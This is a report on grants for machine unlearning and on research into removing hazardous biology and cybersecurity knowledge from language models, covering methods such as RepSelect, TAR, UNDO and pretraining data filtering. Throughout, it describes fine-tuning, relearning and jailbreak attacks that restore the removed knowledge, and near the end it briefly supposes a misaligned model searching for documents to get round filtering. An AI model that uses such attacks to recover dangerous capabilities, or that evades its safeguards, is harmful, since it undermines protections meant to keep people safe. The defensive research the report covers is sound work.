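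The older SAM method resisted the attack better than ILU did. Wang and colleagues say this is because SAM was designed with knowledge of the attack, whereas ILU's protection comes from training on an unrelated task. ILU could therefore have an advantage where nobody can predict how the weights will change, but the threat described in the RFP was a deliberate attack.

ILU also did well on MUSE, a benchmark for removing books and news articles. On the news articles, one round of unrelated fine-tuning restored almost all of the NPO model's word-for-word recall, but none of the ILU model's. The ILU model still had some knowledge of what the articles said, scoring 48.7 after that fine-tuning, compared with 65.0 for NPO. But the model had learned these articles through fine-tuning, which Roger had warned may make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

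### What the money paid for

Wang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, alongside the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the US Army Research Office, Amazon and Cisco. But ILU appeared in peer-reviewed conference proceedings a month after the award, so the team must have done most of the work before the grant began, and the paper is better evidence of why they won the grant than of what the grant funded.

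*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025), a later paper from Liu's lab, is a more likely product of the grant. It also acknowledges Open Philanthropy, together with Schmidt Sciences and the NSF. The paper leaves the loss functions unchanged and studies the optimizer, the algorithm that uses the loss to decide how to change the weights. Most unlearning research uses Adam, which works from the gradient, the exact slope of the loss in every direction. More sophisticated optimizers also use curvature. Cruder ones may keep only the sign of each slope, or may not compute the gradient at all.

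The optimizers that do without the gradient are called zeroth-order. They nudge the weights in a random direction u and see what happens to the loss. A simple version is

estimated gradient = u × [loss(θ + μu) − loss(θ)] / μ

where μ is a small step. A single estimate is very noisy. Averaged over many random directions, though, these estimates follow the slope of a smoothed loss, meaning the average loss over many slightly altered copies of the model. The optimizer therefore tends to settle where forgetting survives random changes to the weights. SAM has a similar aim, but it prepares for the worst small change rather than a typical one.

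Lang and colleagues found that cruder optimizers often gave more robust unlearning. In one experiment, they applied NPO to MUSE with several optimizers, then compressed the models to four bits per weight, which can accidentally restore removed knowledge. Results were similar before compression. Afterwards, models trained with Adam recovered much more of the removed text than those trained with a version of Adam that kept only signs, and the curvature-based optimizer did worst. Because zeroth-order methods remove knowledge less precisely, they propose a hybrid that combines these methods with ordinary gradient steps.

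This is a rather surprising way to make existing methods more robust with little extra effort, and it could be combined with almost any loss function. It has not been shown to remove knowledge in the RFP's sense. Lang and colleagues tested it mainly on MUSE, with some experiments on WMDP and TOFU. Their standard relearning attack trained the model on part of the forget set for a fixed number of steps, such as 100. Resisting this attack is difficult, because the attacker has some of the removed text. But a failure is hard to interpret, because the attack also re-teaches some of that text, as in Lynch and colleagues' Harry Potter test.

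### Other funding and the funder's larger grants

Liu's unlearning research has several sponsors, so it is hard to credit any one grant with a result. According to Michigan State University's *Research Roundup*, the NSF gave $268,000 for his part in a four-year unlearning project with researchers at Stanford and Wayne State. That is more than half the reported size of the Open Philanthropy grant.

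Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, later funded a team that Liu leads with Atlas Wang of the University of Texas at Austin and Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois. According to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, the team is studying reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Such a model might omit sensitive information from its final answer but still include it in its reasoning, so the team wants to remove it from both.

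Open Philanthropy's budget has grown since the two awards. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and projects more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026. The two unlearning grants amount to about 0.3% of the 2025 figure.

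Coefficient Giving has also moved towards much larger grants and quicker decisions. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about 150 times as much as the two unlearning grants together. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. None of the large grants it highlights is specifically for unlearning. The Carnegie Mellon and Michigan State grants should run until about May 2027.

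## Does any method now remove knowledge for good?

Probably no method now permanently removes knowledge from a trained model, although one from 2026 comes much closer than anything the two grantees have published. The most durable protection so far is never teaching the model the knowledge, which a developer has to choose before training starts.

### Editing where the attacker doesn't

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) argues that older methods fail because they change the wrong part of the network. When a model reads hazardous text, its activations vary along many directions, which principal component analysis ranks by how much of the variation each accounts for. On Llama 3.1 8B, the top directions for WMDP's biology text corresponded to words like "virus", "RNA" and "the", while lower-ranked directions responded to specifics, such as the name of one viral strain. The top 50 directions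 also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text.

Sondej and colleagues then simulated a fine-tuning attack. The top 50 directions accounted for 34% of the weight change it made along all the directions they analysed. The share was 33–41% for the older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. This would explain why the older methods damage general ability, since harmless text uses the same directions, and why fine-tuning undoes them, since it works along those directions too.

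RepSelect changes only the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store most facts:

1. Train a small add-on to the model for one pass over the forget set, so that the model displays the unwanted knowledge as fully as possible.
2. With the add-on active, go through the forget set once and add up the gradients for each weight matrix, without changing the weights yet.
3. Find the 512 strongest directions in each summed gradient and shrink the gradient along them.
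4. Apply what is left as a single change to the weights, and discard the add-on.

Step 3 multiplies the component along direction i by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is that direction's strength and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512 directions. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest therefore keeps a tenth of its component. The method does this to both the rows and the columns of the matrix.

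The evaluation follows Deeb and Roger's design. For biology, Sondej and colleagues took 189 WMDP questions and unlearned three paraphrases of each fact. The attacker fine-tuned the model for up to ten passes on the paraphrases for half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The score was the average probability the model gave each token of the correct answer at the point when the attack was most successful. The attack raised it from 0.017 to only 0.033 on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.023 to 0.034 on Qwen 3.5 9B. Across three models and five datasets, the reduction that survived the attack was 4 to 40 times as large as under the best of five older methods. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original, and a run took 5 to 20 minutes.

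Sondej and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows how RepSelect works and concentrates the fine-tuning on the low-ranked directions that it edits. This attacker did worse than the ordinary one, reaching 0.023 on Llama and 0.025 on Qwen. The result shows only that this particular adaptation was a bad one, because someone who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack.

There are other reasons for caution. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. Within that limit, NPO and RMU barely unlearned any biology on Llama, which inflates the ratios. They also tuned each method against the same fine-tuning attack they used for the reported results, whereas a real attacker could adapt the attack to the finished model. A low probability for the right answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because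 the model may give the wrong answers even lower probabilities. The scores can't be compared directly with Deeb and Roger's recovery rates.

RepSelect's forget set consisted of paraphrases of the facts in the test. This is the most important limitation for practical use, because a developer worried about virology can't list every dangerous fact. The result is good evidence that an edit can robustly remove listed facts, but it is still unclear whether one can remove a whole subject.

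A Coefficient Giving grant funded Sondej, so the funder has supported more unlearning research than the two grants in the previous section suggest.

Open Philanthropy had also hoped for a method based on interpretability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They pick the features that respond most and least to hazardous cybersecurity text. They train the model much as RMU does, but push its activations on that text towards the least responsive features and penalise weight changes outside the most responsive ones. On a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, this cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by 3.2 points more than RMU did. But they tested robustness with four styles of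 jailbreak prompt, not by retraining, so the result has little bearing on the RFP's criterion. RepSelect, which grew out of an analysis of the model's activations, is closer to what the funder wanted.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training (TAR), by Tamirisa and others, was the best known of the methods that Open Philanthropy wanted tested. During unlearning, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. The risk is that the training protects only against the simulated attacks. Qi and others found this kind of weakness, since how long the protection lasted depended on the details of the attack.

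In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate. They cite Qi's study and another in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They instead tested a similar method in which the simulated attacker alters activations rather than weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid its effects.

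Newer methods of this type do better, though the attacks tested were mild. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a technique called BECON to NPO. After relearning on 60 samples from the forget set, Zephyr-7B correctly answered 63% of WMDP's biology questions with NPO alone and 36% with BECON added. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) extends the sharpness-aware method from Liu's group by preparing the model for small changes to its activations as well as its weights. In both papers, the attacker gets part of the forget set, so some of the apparent recovery may be the model learning the material again. Both methods also aim to make relearning harder, which isn't the same as removing the knowledge.

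### Damage that looks like robustness

Two evaluations from 2026 show how easily a test can overstate an unlearning method's success. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, published in September, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) attacked versions of Llama 3.1 8B from which various methods had removed WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Relearning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy to the RMU model. Judging from their other figures, the original model scored about 56% and RMU had removed about 27 points, so the attack recovered essentially all of the lost accuracy.

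Three methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, severely damaged the model. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing on the hazardous questions and on safe questions about biology and computer security, and general accuracy also dropped severely. The model then regained at most 1.2 points, which would place these methods among the most robust in the study if recovery were the only measure. Three other methods also showed almost no recovery, because they had removed almost no knowledge.

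A low recovery score can therefore mean that the knowledge is gone, that it was never removed, or that the model is too damaged to express it, even after a short round of fine-tuning. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring accuracy before the attack and separately testing the model's retained ability. A broken model is easy to produce and no developer would release it, so a robustness claim without a test of retained ability is worth very little.

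*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, from August, shows that the usual test of retained ability is too coarse. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe, expert-level biology questions close to the hazardous ones. They attacked the models using only prompts, without retraining. The table gives percent accuracy for Llama 3 8B; ELM, SimNPO and OrthoGrad are newer unlearning methods.

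| Method | Hazardous questions | Same, under the best jailbreak | MMLU | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69 | – | 60 | 100 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 54 | 48 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 49 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 37 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 54 | 38 |

RMU looks far more robust than the others, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by a third and reduced its accuracy on the nearby safe questions to the level of guessing. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered MMLU by only about one point, yet accuracy on the nearby questions fell from 98% to 47%. MMLU didn't detect this drop because few of its questions are close to the subject. RepSelect's main checks were MMLU and Wikipedia text, so it needs a test on nearby safe questions before anyone can say how much safe virology knowledge the model loses.

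The attack on Zephyr-7B also shows how much the results depend on the attacker's effort. The best jailbreak raised the RMU model's score to only 36%, whereas Łucki and colleagues had reached 54% with an optimised prefix of the same type.

### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Even a perfect edit to a model's behaviour can leave the knowledge in place. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same predictions, learned Korean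 about as slowly as the English-only model. Both imitators had been trained to behave the same way, so the difference must have come from what was left in the formerly bilingual model's weights.

This suggests a method in which the developer first suppresses the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning technique, then trains a new model to imitate the suppressed one (distillation). The new model learns only from the old one's outputs. Suppressed knowledge has little effect on those outputs, so the new model learns very little of it.

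Training a new model from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

In UNDO, α (from 0 to 1) sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β scales the noise. A larger α makes the unlearning more robust, but the model takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

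Those results come from removing Korean, or multiplication and division, from small models. On WMDP, with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, UNDO still slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. A large developer could distill on far more text, but this has not yet been shown to make UNDO work as well on WMDP as it did in the small models.

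Their attackers also trained on the forget set. In the small experiments, they compared the unlearned model with one that had never learned the subject. This largely distinguishes recovering knowledge from teaching it again, since relearning the subject faster than that model suggests some knowledge was left over. They had no such comparison for Gemma. Open Philanthropy also helped fund this work by supporting Lee.

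### Never teaching it

O'Brien and colleagues tested the most direct alternative, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove biology related to biological threats. A list of key terms flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier could then clear the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

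The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models substantially resisted relearning this material throughout, for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

This attack is a stricter test than the RFP's criterion because it gives the adversary the missing information. A model trained on perfectly filtered data would meet the criterion almost by definition, since nobody can extract information the weights never held. Real filters are imperfect, though, and a model may infer a missing fact from documents that pass the filter.

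O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model that knows nothing won't necessarily score near 25%, the result expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The same problem affects most of the WMDP scores in the unlearning literature.

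Filtering did not stop models from answering well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Adding a method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, as RMU does, blocked this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Supplying the passage falls outside the RFP's criterion, and an attacker who already has it may gain little from the model. This weakness in filtering matters more for a misaligned model that can search for documents itself.

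Running 10,000 steps isn't a large obstacle either, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think the bottleneck would be good data, and note that creating WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a way to strengthen filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one gradient ascent step on some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. At one billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size,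 from 3 times as many tokens for the smallest model to 20 times as many for the largest.

This is a large relative gain on a very small base. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training data. Filtering alone also looks far weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, probably because predicting medical prose is easier to relearn than answering specific questions.

### What developers use

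Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues found several developers that publicly mentioned filtering harmful content in 2025, but none that explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some of its dual-use capabilities, so this protection is not permanent.

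There is no good public evidence that any major developer relies on unlearning, probably because most methods damage the model too much for the protection they give, and developers have alternatives. Filtering the training data is cheap, and companies that keep their model's weights private can also filter its inputs and outputs. Of these two kinds of filtering, only data filtering still helps if someone steals the weights.
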